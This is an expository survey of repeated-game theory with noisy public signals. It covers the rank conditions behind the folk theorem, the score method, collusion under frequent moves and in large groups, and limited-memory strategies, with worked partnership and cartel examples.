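Each player has a table with one row per action, listing the probability of each signal when the player takes that action and everyone else follows the plan. The theorem uses two properties of these tables, both stated in terms of rank, the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others.

**Individual full rank** means that the table of player i has rank |Aᵢ|, the number of that player's actions. Each action then produces signal probabilities that no mixture of the player's other actions can reproduce, so suitable continuation payoffs can make the player willing to take it.

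**Pairwise full rank** requires the tables of two players i and j, stacked on top of each other, to have rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1. The rank can't be higher, because the row for following the plan appears in both tables.

With the single bad signal, the stacked matrix for two working partners has rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6) for partner 1 and the same two rows for partner 2. Its rank is therefore 2, but pairwise full rank requires 3. With b1 and b2, the matrix has three different rows, (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). These are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and the condition holds.

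The theorem also needs the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, as Fudenberg and Maskin's does for three or more players. It comes in two main versions:

- **Nash-threat version.** If all efficient action profiles have pairwise full rank for every pair of players, patient players can sustain any payoff vector in the interior of this set that gives everyone more than some equilibrium of the stage game.
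- **Minmax version.** If, in addition, all pure action profiles have individual full rank, patient players can sustain every payoff vector in the interior of the set.

In the partnership the two versions cover the same payoffs.

The Nash-threat version has a weaker condition. *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin* found that a single profile with pairwise full rank is enough, and that the players may randomize in it. In Green and Porter's cartel, if two firms always produce the same output, an extra unit from either has the same effect on the price, so the firms can't tell from the price which of them cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin write that such cartel equilibria are inefficient "only because they are symmetric", and that even slight asymmetry restores the folk theorem, in a passage quoted in *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), a memo on the article.

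For example, suppose two firms each produce one unit or two, and the price depends on the total. Firm 1 produces two units 1% of the time, and firm 2 does so 2% of the time. If firm 1 switches to always producing two, the total is four with probability 2%, but if firm 2 switches, that probability is 1%. The two deviations lead to slightly different price patterns, so with at least three price levels the firms can in principle tell them apart.

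A slight difference in the evidence about who shirked satisfies the theorem, but it would be of little use to real firms, because weak evidence requires large transfers. Suppose that when one partner shirks, his own part breaks with probability 0.21 and the other's with probability 0.19. Pairwise full rank still holds, but the transfer has to be 50 instead of 5, and even with cash transfers the partners need a δ of 0.96.

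### How many signals the players need

The rank conditions set a minimum for the number of different signals:

| Actions per player | Signals needed for individual full rank | Signals needed for pairwise full rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |

With at least this many signals, almost any choice of probabilities meets the condition. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) point this out for pairwise full rank in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*. The partners in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's model have too few signals, since they see only success or failure.

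The number of signals needed doesn't depend on the number of players. Three signals could in principle be enough for a hundred partners who each work or shirk, provided that no two partners' shirking shifts the signal probabilities in the same or exactly opposite directions. With so many partners, some of those directions must be very close together, so the transfers would have to be correspondingly large.

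### The best score in each direction

In *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, Fudenberg and Levine (1994) find the limits of what patient players can achieve by solving a one-period problem for each way of weighting the players' payoffs. This avoids building a separate strategy for every payoff, which would make the proof impractically long.

Choose a weight λᵢ for each player. Together the weights define a direction. Equal weights, for example, point towards a higher total, and weights of 1 and 0 point towards a higher payoff for player 1 alone. For a given action profile a, the players then look for a payoff vector v and adjustments xᵢ(y) that make the weighted sum of payoffs Σ λᵢvᵢ as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

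1. vᵢ = uᵢ(a) + Σ π(y|a)xᵢ(y) for every player i.
2. vᵢ ≥ uᵢ(a′) + Σ π(y|a′)xᵢ(y) for every profile a′ in which only player i deviates.
3. Σ λᵢxᵢ(y) ≤ 0 after every signal y.

The adjustment xᵢ(y) is the change in player i's future payoff after signal y, measured in units of today's payoff. The promised continuation payoff is therefore vᵢ + xᵢ(y)(1−δ)/δ. Writing it this way removes the discount factor from the problem.

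Condition 1 ensures that players receive the promised value v, and condition 2 deters deviations, as in the test for self-generating sets. The new condition 3 allows value to be moved between players or destroyed after a signal, but not created, because players who already have the highest weighted sum they can sustain can't promise a higher one after a good signal.

The score in a direction is the highest weighted sum over all action profiles. It is an upper bound on the weighted sum of equilibrium payoffs at every discount factor. If the payoff vectors that satisfy all these bounds form a set of full dimension, the set of PPE payoffs converges to it as δ approaches 1. The folk theorem therefore holds if the bounds exclude no feasible and individually rational payoffs.

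With equal weights and a single bad signal, the partners must destroy value to satisfy condition 3, and the score is 3.33. With signals b1 and b2, the adjustments (−5, 5) and (5, −5) satisfy condition 3 with equality, no value is lost, and the score is 4.

Tangent lines to the payoff set have many slopes, so the players also need such adjustments for unequal weights. If partner 1's payoff counts double, he should lose 4.58 after b1 while partner 2 gains 9.17, and he should gain 2.92 after b2 while partner 2 loses 5.83. These transfers keep the weighted sum the same after each signal and make both partners just willing to work. With more than two players, Wolitzky shows that finding suitable transfers for each pair is enough, since the players can combine them.

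Solving the problem in every direction gives the whole limit set. Take the original good-or-bad signal, with a 30% chance of a good signal when both shirk. The payoffs that patient partners can approach then form a quadrilateral with these corners:

| | Mutual shirking | Partner 1 favoured | Equal treatment | Partner 2 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of failure | (0, 0) | (2.27, 0.45) | (1.67, 1.67) | (0.45, 2.27) |
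| Two kinds of failure | (0, 0) | (2.67, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2.67) |

The second row is the full set of feasible and individually rational payoffs. The coarser signal reduces the partners' efficiency and rules out the most lopsided arrangements.

*Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* gives an example in which two competing capitalists, each with hidden actions, may both become worse off if they merge their firms and split the profits. In the partnership, the partners would suffer a similar loss if they stopped recording which part had broken.

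### Why a curved boundary leaves enough room

In the one-period problem, players can move promises any distance along a straight line, but in the repeated game every promise must come from a bounded set of payoffs that the players can deliver. The proof must therefore show that patient players move their promises so little that a curved boundary is almost as good as a straight one.

A disc of payoff pairs with radius 0.5 lies inside the partnership's feasible set and has the point (1.9, 1.9) at its upper right. To deliver 1.9 each, both partners work and receive 2 today. This is slightly more than the promise, so the promises for tomorrow can average slightly less than 1.9, which places them just inside the disc. After b1 or b2, these promises move parallel to the tangent line by the transfer of 5.

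At a discount factor δ, the inward step is 0.14(1−δ)/δ and the sideways shift is 7.07(1−δ)/δ, both measured as distances in the plane. The table compares the shift with the sideways room that the disc offers at that depth:

| Discount factor δ | Shift needed to deter shirking | Room inside the disc | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.038 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.0071 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 0.9999 | 0.00071 | 0.0038 | Yes |

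The shift is of order 1−δ, while the room is of order √(1−δ) because a circle bends away from its tangent very slowly at first. When 1−δ falls by a factor of ten, so does the shift, but the room falls only by a factor of about three. For this point on the disc, δ has to be at least about 0.997.

The general proof applies the same reasoning to every boundary point of a smooth convex set (one without corners) that lies strictly inside all the ceilings. At interior points, the players can play a stage-game equilibrium today and slightly adjust the payoffs promised for tomorrow, whatever the signal. At a high enough δ, the whole set is self-generating, so all its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs. Smooth sets can approximate any convex set of full dimension arbitrarily closely, including one with corners such as (2, 2).

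The required patience rises quickly near a corner. A disc that reaches (1.99, 1.99) must have a radius of no more than about 0.12 to fit inside the feasible set. With that radius, the same calculation requires a δ of about 0.99993. Other smooth shapes, or strategies tailored to the game, may require less patience.

### When only one player's payoff counts

If the weights are 1 for player 1 and 0 for everyone else, condition 3 prevents any signal from raising player 1's future payoff. A transfer from player 1 to player 2 then counts as a loss because player 2's payoff has no weight, so any incentive given to player 1 lowers the score.

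The players avoid the problem by choosing actions for which player 1 needs no incentive. In the partnership, player 1's highest payoff is 3, which he gets when he shirks and partner 2 works. Shirking is his best choice, so his promised payoff can be the same after every signal. Partner 2 needs a reason to work alone, but the weights don't restrict his future payoff, and individual full rank guarantees that suitable rewards exist. The same argument works in any game, because a player who gets his highest stage-game payoff can't gain by changing his action.

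For the lowest payoff of player 1, the weight is −1 and no signal may lower his future payoff further. The players again choose actions such that player 1's is a best response to the others'. An equilibrium of the stage game always qualifies, and using it gives the Nash-threat version. To push player 1 down to his minmax payoff, the others may have to take actions that reduce their own current payoffs. They will do so only if the signals reveal whether each of them is carrying out the punishment, so the minmax version also requires individual full rank. Wolitzky notes that this condition need only hold for the punishers, in one minmax profile against each player.

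### A weaker condition and a corrected proof

Individual full rank fails whenever a player has two actions with the same effect on the signal. For instance, a project might fail equally often whether a partner shirks by sleeping or by reading a newspaper, but the partners don't need to know which he did.

Pairwise identifiability allows for this by requiring that the rank of the two stacked tables equal the sum of their separate ranks, minus 1. A partner with two ways of shirking has three actions, but his table has rank 2. The stack for the example with b1 and b2 still has rank 3, which equals 2 + 2 − 1. The condition can also hold when a player has more actions than there are signals, which makes individual full rank impossible.

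Undetectable deviations are a problem if they are profitable. Efficient actions rule this out when each player's payoff depends only on his own action and the signal. If a player could raise his payoff without changing the signal probabilities, nobody else would be worse off, so the original actions would not have been efficient.

Lemma 5.5 of the original article uses this condition. It states that if a pure action profile is pairwise identifiable, and some continuation payoffs can deter all deviations from it, then transfers alone can deter them too. Songzi Du noticed that the published proof was wrong. A later *Erratum* gives a new proof of the lemma as stated.

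The new proof rules out the only way transfers could fail. They would fail only if some combination of deviations by two players were profitable as a whole but its effects on the signals cancelled out, leaving nothing on which to base a transfer. Pairwise identifiability implies that any such combination splits into two parts, one for each player, and that each part is undetectable by itself. Since some continuation payoffs deter all deviations, neither part can be profitable, so the combination cannot be profitable either.

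### Players whose interests coincide

The dimension condition fails in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, where all players always receive the same payoff. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) extended the score method to such games by applying it repeatedly.

The first application to the three-player game yields the line segment of payoffs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). A segment has no interior in three dimensions, so no smooth set fits inside it. The second application therefore allows only promised payoffs on the line through that segment. Since one of the three players can always secure 1/4, the set shrinks to the segment from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (1, 1, 1). This set is still one-dimensional, so the procedure stops, and patient players can approach every payoff in it.

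The method also applies when the players restrict their strategies. If the two partners always act alike, all promises lie on the line of equal payoffs, condition 3 rules out transfers, and the highest score corresponds to 1.67 each, as before.

Another use is to find when patient players can reach an efficient payoff exactly. All their promised payoffs must then lie on a flat part of the efficient frontier, where one player's loss is another's gain at a constant rate. The partnership's frontier has no flat part with (2, 2) in its interior. In 2001, Athey and Bagwell found exactly efficient equilibria in a duopoly where firms report their costs before they set prices, and the 2007 article generalizes their conditions. If every promised payoff is efficient, the players can never all prefer another equilibrium, so the arrangement is protected against renegotiation.

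### Separate signals and short-lived opponents

Identifying the deviator is easiest when each player has his own signal. A game has a product structure if each player's action affects only his own part of the public signal and the noise in each part is independent of the noise in the others. Two salespeople with separate territories might come close to this structure.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, show how transfers work in this case. Each player's future payoff depends on his own signal in a way that deters him from deviating. Another player's future payoff changes by an offsetting amount, so that the weighted sum stays constant. This doesn't affect the second player's incentives, because he can't influence the first player's signal. With a product structure and incomes that depend only on a player's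 own action and the signal, the Nash-threat folk theorem needs no rank condition.

The folk theorem in *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* also relies on separate signals. It extends to noisy monitoring if the game has a product structure, individual full rank and a public lottery. The theorem uses a different minmax payoff because players who randomize to punish someone must expect the same current-period payoff from each action they might play.

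Separate signals don't help a long-run player who faces a new opponent every period. These opponents don't care about the future, so they can't receive a transfer. Every incentive for the long-run player therefore has to destroy value, just as when only one player's payoff counts.

In the earlier example with the coin toss between Up and Down, the long-run player could get at most 2 when everyone saw her actions. Fudenberg and Levine suppose that the public signal instead misreports her action with probability ε. Against Left, Up gives her 2 more than Down today, so she has to lose more in the future when the signal says Up. The required penalty is 2/(1−2ε). She suffers it with probability ε even when she chooses Down, which leaves her with

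2 − 2ε/(1−2ε)

for error rates up to 20%. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, her best payoff is 1.75. The loss disappears as the errors do, but no amount of patience removes it at a given error rate. With a long-lived opponent it would not arise, since patient players could then sustain the same payoffs as with visible actions.

### When nobody knows what the signals mean

The theorem assumes that players know how likely each signal is after each action. Real partners may know that effort helps without knowing how much. In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's model, chance picks one of several states at the start. The state determines the signal probabilities and possibly the payoffs, and no player observes it.

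If public strategies would form an equilibrium in every state even if the players knew the state, no player's best choice depends on beliefs about it. The score method then still applies, with separate payoffs for each player in each state. The proof of the folk theorem also assumes statewise full rank, which means that for any two states, some action profile produces signals that reveal which is the true one, even if one player deviates. With two actions per player, this condition requires at least four signals.

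The condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, as two partnerships with three possible results show. In one, the partners don't know which of them is more productive, and the folk theorem holds. In the other, they know partner 1's productivity but not partner 2's, and their payoffs in this type of equilibrium can stay below the efficient level at every discount factor.

In both examples, the partners could work out the state if everyone followed the plan, and the folk theorem would hold if they knew the state from the start. The examples differ in whether a deviation can be mistaken for a different state. In one example, partner 2's effort may be either fully productive or half as productive, so a less able partner who always works produces the same results as an able one who works half the time. Incentives that penalize the able partner for shirking therefore also lower the future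 payoffs of the less able one, who has done nothing wrong. In the other example, the uncertainty is about which partner is more productive, and the partners can choose actions that avoid this overlap.

Equilibria in which players act on their beliefs about the state might do better in the second partnership, but the ones Fudenberg and Yamamoto study work for any initial beliefs.

### Games that change over time

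In a stochastic game, today's actions also affect which stage game the players face tomorrow, as when a firm's investment adds to its future capacity. Folk theorems with noisy public signals exist for these games too, but their implications depend on how patience is modeled. Very patient players may wait through many changes of circumstance, so their starting position can lose its importance. If periods become shorter while discounting and the speed of change stay the same per year, the payoffs players can sustain typically still depend on their starting position.

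## When signals weaken as players grow more patient: frequent moves and large groups

The folk theorem for noisy signals holds the signal fixed while δ rises towards 1, as if the players came to care more about the future. But δ also rises when players make decisions more often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, it is 0.905 for partners who choose their effort once a year and 0.9997 for partners who choose it every day. A day's results are much weaker evidence of effort than a year's, so partners who choose more often are more patient per period but have worse information.

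In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce and colleagues distinguish shortening the period over which players hold their actions fixed from lowering the interest rate or shortening the reporting lag. When signals are noisy, the effect of shortening this period depends on what kind of news the players receive.

### Complaints and compliments

Suppose the partners learn about their work only from customers' complaints. These arrive at random, at an average rate of β a year if both partners work and μ a year if one shirks. Let Δ be the length of a period in years and r the annual interest rate, so that δ = e^(−rΔ). In a short period, the chance of a complaint is about βΔ if both work and μΔ if one shirks. In the earlier notation, 1−p is βΔ and p−q is (μ−β)Δ. The best symmetric payoff therefore tends to

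2 − (1−p)/(p−q) = 2 − β/(μ−β).

The condition for cooperation, δ(3p−2q) ≥ 1, becomes (1−rΔ)(1 + (2μ−3β)Δ) ≥ 1. For short periods, this holds if the interest rate r is below 2μ−3β, which doesn't depend on the period length Δ. If complaints arrive once a year when both partners are honest (β = 1) and five times a year when one shirks (μ = 5), each partner gets 1.75 at any interest rate below 700%.

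Partners who move less often can do better because they can wait for stronger evidence. If they fix their effort for a month, they can ignore a single complaint and punish only when two or more arrive in the same month. That is 20 times as likely if one of them shirks. The table gives the payoff from each rule and the highest annual interest rate at which it deters shirking:

| Partners choose effort | Punish any complaint: payoff | Highest r | Punish only two or more in a period: payoff | Highest r |
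|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.69 | 439% | 1.95 | 138% |
| Weekly | 1.74 | 618% | 1.96 | 42% |
| Daily | 1.75 | 687% | 1.96 | 6.4% |
| Hourly | 1.75 | 699% | 1.96 | 0.27% |

At an interest rate of 10%, partners who choose their effort weekly can wait for two complaints in the same week before punishing. Partners who choose their effort daily also have to punish some single complaints, because two on the same day are too rare to deter anyone. As the period shrinks to zero, the partners have to rely on single complaints alone. If the period stays fixed and the interest rate falls instead, they can wait for three complaints, then four, and the payoff approaches 2.

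Now suppose customers send only compliments, five a year if both partners work and one a year if one shirks. Silence is then the evidence of shirking, and it is e^(4Δ) times as likely when one partner shirks. If partners choose their effort every quarter, this factor is 2.7 and the best symmetric payoff is 1.42. If they choose monthly, the factor is only 1.4, and false alarms would lower each partner's payoff by 2.5, more than cooperation is worth. Partners who choose their effort more often than about every 37 days can't sustain any symmetric cooperation, however low the interest rate.

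A complaint is rare on any given day, but it remains five times as likely if someone shirks. By contrast, satisfied customers are silent on 98.6% of days when both partners work and 99.7% of days when one shirks, so punishing silence would penalize honest partners almost as often as shirkers.

### Prices that move gradually

A market price reflects many small transactions, and it may drift without any sudden event. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* studies a duopoly like Green and Porter's in which the price noise follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed. If firms can change their output every Δ years, the average price over a period has variance σ²/Δ, so shorter periods give noisier averages. As Δ falls to zero with the interest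 rate fixed, the best symmetric payoff falls to the profit of the one-period equilibrium.

The best symmetric strategy uses a tail test, in which the firms start a price war if the average price falls below some cutoff. The partnership shows why this fails. Suppose that a year of shirking by one partner lowers joint output by s standard deviations of a year's noise. Over a period of length Δ, the drop is only s√Δ standard deviations. If the cutoff lies z standard deviations below the output of honest partners, shirking raises the chance of punishment by about s√Δ × φ(z), where φ is the height of the normal curve. A false alarm has a probability of about φ(z)/z when z is large. Dividing the second by the first gives the cost of false alarms to each partner:

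loss ≈ 1/(z·s·√Δ).

To keep this loss below 2, the partners have to move the cutoff outwards in proportion to 1/√Δ. The chance of a result beyond the cutoff then shrinks exponentially in 1/Δ. The harshest punishment, ending all cooperation, takes away about 2/(rΔ) in units of a period's payoff, which grows only in proportion to 1/Δ. When periods are short enough, the punishment is too small to make up for its rarity.

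With s = 2 and an interest rate of 10%, the best symmetric payoffs are:

| Partners choose effort | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.95 |
| Monthly | 1.80 |
| Weekly | 1.31 |
| Every three days | 0.71 |
| Daily | 0 |

Partners who choose their effort daily would need an interest rate of about 0.1% a year or less to cooperate at all. The order of limits matters here too, because for any fixed period, a falling interest rate brings the payoff back to 2. Extreme values of a normal signal are arbitrarily strong evidence, and very patient partners can wait for them. Very long periods are also harmful, since a partner who cheats can profit for years before anyone responds. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusive profits are highest when the period has an intermediate length.

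In one simulation, it is easy to tell from the price chart whether the firms are colluding, yet they still can't sustain collusion if they act often enough. They can't base a punishment on the average price over many short periods, because each firm would produce more after seeing a few high prices. Partners who can see their signals during a block slack off in the same way.

Collusion still fails if the firms are treated unequally. Suppose one firm serves the whole market while the other stays idle, and they swap roles from time to time. The idle firm is tempted to produce in secret. To deter it, the active firm could keep its role longer after a low price, but then the active firm would gain by producing too much and driving the price down itself. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that no such arrangement raises total profit above the one-period level in the limit, even if the firms can sign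 contracts for payments that depend on the price.

This part of the result relies on firms being able to adjust output by small amounts. In the two-action partnership, the partner whose turn it is to rest is already shirking and can't reduce effort further. Very patient partners who take turns can therefore average payoffs close to 1 each, even if they act very often.

Firms can escape the result by changing what they observe. The makers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried and failed to collude by monitoring a target price. They then had their trade association collect each firm's output figures every month, and firms that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this replaced a continuous signal of total supply with monthly figures for each firm.

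### When cheating makes results more erratic

The collapse also depends on assuming that actions change the signal's average but not its variance. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) varies this assumption in a game between one long-run player and a stream of short-lived opponents, where incentives can be provided only by destroying value.

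If cheating makes the signal more variable, the long-run player's best payoff approaches full efficiency as periods shrink and the interest rate then falls. Suppose cheating raises the standard deviation by 10%. A result at least four standard deviations below normal is then more than four times as likely under cheating, and one at least six below is 25 times as likely. These ratios don't depend on the length of the period, so players can set an extreme cutoff without weakening the evidence.

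If cheating makes the signal less variable, values near the middle are the strongest evidence of cheating. These values are only slightly more likely under cheating when the difference in variance is small, so the player can gain from cooperation only if that difference is large enough. Fudenberg and Levine call the case of equal variances a knife-edge, at least when the long-run player has only two actions. The impossibility result is therefore less general than it first appears, since real misconduct may well affect the signal's variance.

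### Transfers still work in continuous time

Gradual noise is less damaging when the signals show who deviated. In *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, Bernard and Frei (2016) prove a folk theorem for any number of players who act continuously and observe signals with Brownian noise. They move to continuous time first and then let the interest rate fall to zero. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms fail to collude under the same order of limits because the price responds in the same way to either firm's output.

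The conditions are close to those of the folk theorem with fixed signals, except that the players must tell deviations apart by their effect on the average direction of the signals. Two partners who each choose between working and shirking therefore need at least two separate signals, such as one about each part of their project. Bernard and Frei add a condition for the points where one player's payoff is highest or lowest, because the transfers needed near those points could otherwise grow without limit.

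In this setting, the players respond to every small piece of news by transferring a little continuation payoff from one to another. These transfers follow a tangent to the set of promised payoffs, and because the set is curved, they push the promised payoffs outwards at an average rate proportional to r². The players offset this by choosing actions that pay slightly more today than the promised average, which lets the promised payoffs drift inwards at a rate proportional to r. When r is small enough, the inward drift exceeds the outward push and the promised payoffs stay inside the set. The players don't use a tail test, so they don't have to wait for rare results.

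Bernard and Frei also find that the set of equilibrium payoffs depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio divided by √r, where r is the interest rate. Making players more patient by cutting r to a quarter of its value therefore has the same effect as doubling the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Discounting against detectability

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, drop the assumption that signals come from a process in continuous time and let patience and information vary together in any way. They measure how well a signal reveals a deviation from action profile a to a′ by its detectability:

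Σ (π(y|a) − π(y|a′))² / π(y|a),

where the sum runs over all signals y. For shirking in the running example, this is 0.3²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.1 = 1.

Their first theorem limits what any Nash equilibrium can achieve. For every player and every deviation,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

Each quantity is a discounted average over the whole game. If detectability is far below 1−δ, the right side is close to zero, so the players can sustain only behavior that leaves almost nothing to gain from deviating in a single period. The theorem also covers private signals and private strategies, and even games in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and tells each player what to do.

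The square root makes the bound much tighter than earlier ones, which grew in proportion to 1/(1−δ). The earlier bounds were derived by looking at one moment at a time. Players can create a strong incentive at one moment by making much of future play depend on what happens then, but this leaves less of the future to reward good conduct at other moments.

In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the players see a separate signal of each other's action, and full cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. If each signal is right only 51% of the time, the bound on the average payoff is 0.5 at δ = 0.99 and about 0.87 at δ = 0.999.

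A second theorem gives a partial converse. If detectability is far above 1−δ, patient players can sustain almost every payoff vector that gives everyone more than a stage-game equilibrium does. The theorem assumes that the public signal has a separate part for each player, that the noise is independent across these parts, and that no signal is extremely rare.

Frequent moves are an intermediate case between the two theorems. When periods are short, detectability is about 16Δ in the example with complaints and 4Δ in the one with gradual noise, while 1−δ is about rΔ. The ratio of detectability to 1−δ therefore stays near 16/r or 4/r however short the period is. Since neither patience nor noise dominates, details such as whether the news is good or bad can determine the outcome.

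This middle ground can be wide. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in a prisoner's dilemma with frequent moves and separate signals, players can't get within 0.1 of the efficient payoff of 1 unless the ratio is at least 2. Their construction gets players that close when the ratio is about 339.

### How fast payoffs approach the limit

With a fixed public signal, the gap between the PPE payoffs and the edge of the feasible set shrinks in proportion to √(1−δ), so 1−δ has to become about a hundred times smaller for the gap to become ten times smaller.

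Corners of the feasible set help to explain the square root. A smooth set that comes within a distance ε of a corner must curve with a radius of about ε. Moving promises sideways by an amount of order 1−δ then takes them about (1−δ)²/ε past the set's boundary, while the inward step available to offset this is about (1−δ)ε. The promises stay inside only if ε is at least of order √(1−δ).

Johannes Hörner and Satoru Takahashi asked in 2016 whether private strategies or private signals could make equilibrium payoffs approach the edge faster. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that they can't do so significantly. For any fixed imperfect signal, the gap between Nash equilibrium payoffs and the edge can't shrink at a rate of (1−δ) to a power greater than ½. The gap depends on 1−δ divided by detectability, so weaker signals widen it. If detectability falls to a hundredth of its value, 1−δ must also fall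 to about a hundredth of its value to keep the gap the same.

### Many players and one noisy signal

Information about each player can also become scarce as the group grows. In a group of a thousand, a single total reveals very little about any one member. The folk theorem's rank conditions don't capture this problem, since three signals can in principle satisfy them for a group of any size.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give an example in which group size matters only when there is noise. The players see a signal showing whether everybody cooperated. If nobody makes mistakes, each player alone can change the signal, so cooperation requires the same patience in a group of any size. But if each member of a group of a thousand defects by mistake 1% of the time, everybody cooperates in only about one period in 23,000, so one member's choice hardly affects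 the signal.

In their general model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome with some independent noise, and the public signal depends only on these outcomes. They measure the information available to the group by the signal's channel capacity, a concept from information theory. It is the largest possible value of the mutual information between the outcomes X and the signal Y,

C = max Σ P(x, y) × log( P(y|x) / P(y) ),

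taken over all the distributions of outcomes that the players' actions can produce. Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcomes from seeing the signal. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most one bit, and in general C can't exceed the logarithm of the number of signals.

Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player, C/N, is far below 1−δ. Because the noise is independent across players, the information the signal carries about each player adds up to at most C, so the average player's action can have only a small influence on the signal. If the players see a market price or a joint output with a fixed number of possible values, 1/(1−δ) must grow at least in proportion to the size of the group for cooperation to remain possible. Online ratings avoid the problem because each seller has a separate score, so total capacity grows with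 the number of sellers.

The theorem limits the average temptation across players, so a few players may still face large temptations. For instance, when one seller serves thousands of buyers, the buyers can sustain good quality by watching only the seller.

The condition is nearly tight. Suppose a random audit publicly reveals each player's outcome with probability about C/N. Players can then sustain almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium, as long as (1−δ)N log(N)/C is close to zero. This differs from the necessary condition only by the factor log N, which is about 7 for a thousand players.

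Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof divides play into blocks. Each player builds up rewards or penalties from the signals about his own conduct, and these determine the payoffs the group aims for in the next block. Long blocks average out random errors in the signals, as in Radner's reviews, but if one player's total becomes abnormally large, everyone's behavior has to change for the rest of the block. This is more likely in larger groups, which is why the factor log N appears.

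### Why punishing everyone fails in large groups

Collective punishment requires far more patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky study co-linear equilibria, in which all continuation payoffs lie on a single line, as they do when everyone prospers or suffers together. Such equilibria can support cooperation only if 1/(1−δ) grows almost exponentially with group size, even if everyone sees every individual outcome.

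The requirement grows quickly in the partnership example. Each member has a task that fails with probability 0.1 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. Each gets 2 if all work and 0 if all shirk, and a member gains 1 by shirking alone. The group ends cooperation if at least 40% of the tasks fail in one period. Under this rule, each member's payoff is about 1.

| Group size | Chance of a false alarm per period | Lowest discount factor |
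|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.986 |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.9996 |
| 50 | 0.000002% | 0.99999998 |

A less extreme test wouldn't solve the problem. If a large group punished whenever 20% of the tasks failed, one member's shirking would raise the chance of punishment by only about a third. If the punishment were severe enough to deter shirking, each member would then lose about 3 to false alarms, more than cooperation is worth. To limit this loss, the group has to punish only after results that almost never occur, and the punishment must be correspondingly enormous. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms have the same problem. The penalty their tail test needs grows exponentially with the variance of the noise, but shorter periods raise the largest available penalty only in proportion to that variance.

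Large groups therefore need penalties aimed at individuals, even when they can observe only a few members at a time. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, a government-permitted cartel of more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors each producer's sales and can impound syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize farms.

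## Whether the equilibria survive limited memory, private information and renegotiation

Even when players are patient and the signal is informative, the strategies behind the folk theorem may require them to remember every past signal, agree on what each one was, know the discount factor exactly, and carry out punishments that hurt them all. Economists have objected to each of these requirements, and the replies to their objections preserve different parts of the theory.

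### Forgetting old signals

Two partners who keep a running balance of debts need to know only the current balance, but that balance depends on every accusation since the start. A partner who remembered only the last hundred signals couldn't calculate it. Permanent punishment has the same problem, since partners may be shirking today because of a single bad signal from long ago.

Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, show that patient players do not need to remember old signals. The strategies divide time into blocks with two phases. In the regular phase, which lasts M periods, the players start from a target for their continuation payoffs and follow the strategies of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin. In the communication phase, which lasts N periods, they use their actions to announce the target for the next block, and can then forget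 what led to it. At any moment they need to remember at most the last M + 2N periods, which cover the previous announcement, the regular phase after it and the current announcement.

As δ approaches 1, δᴺ must approach 1 and δᴹ must approach 0. Communication is then so brief and so rare that payoffs during it hardly count. At δ = 0.999, for example, a communication phase of N = 20 periods lowers the weight on later payoffs by 2%, while a regular phase of M = 5,000 periods lowers it by more than 99%.

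When players send messages by working or shirking, they also change today's payoffs, so a player might send the wrong message because it gives a higher payoff. The players remove this temptation with a public lottery. With a small probability, they disregard the message, and their later payoffs instead offset what each gained or lost during the communication phase. They also have only finitely many messages for infinitely many targets, so they agree on a finite list and use the lottery to reach the targets in between. Because the others see only noisy signals of each action, the players repeat every message many times. They also space the listed targets slightly further apart so that the averages still cover every target they need despite errors.

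The theorem has stricter conditions than the original. No action profile may produce signal probabilities that are a weighted sum of those from other profiles, so there must be at least as many signals as action profiles. Two partners who each work or shirk need four signals instead of three, and two players with ten actions each need 100 instead of 19. The partnership with two kinds of failure has only three signals, so it doesn't meet this condition. Hörner and Olszewski don't know whether the original rank conditions would be enough, or whether players need the lottery.

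With three or more players, the theorem covers payoffs above the minmax, but with two it covers only payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. Neither of two players would honestly announce his own worst payoff, so each must be able to impose the other's. This requires a target that gives both players their worst payoffs, which they reach by playing the stage-game equilibrium. The memory they need is finite at each discount factor but grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

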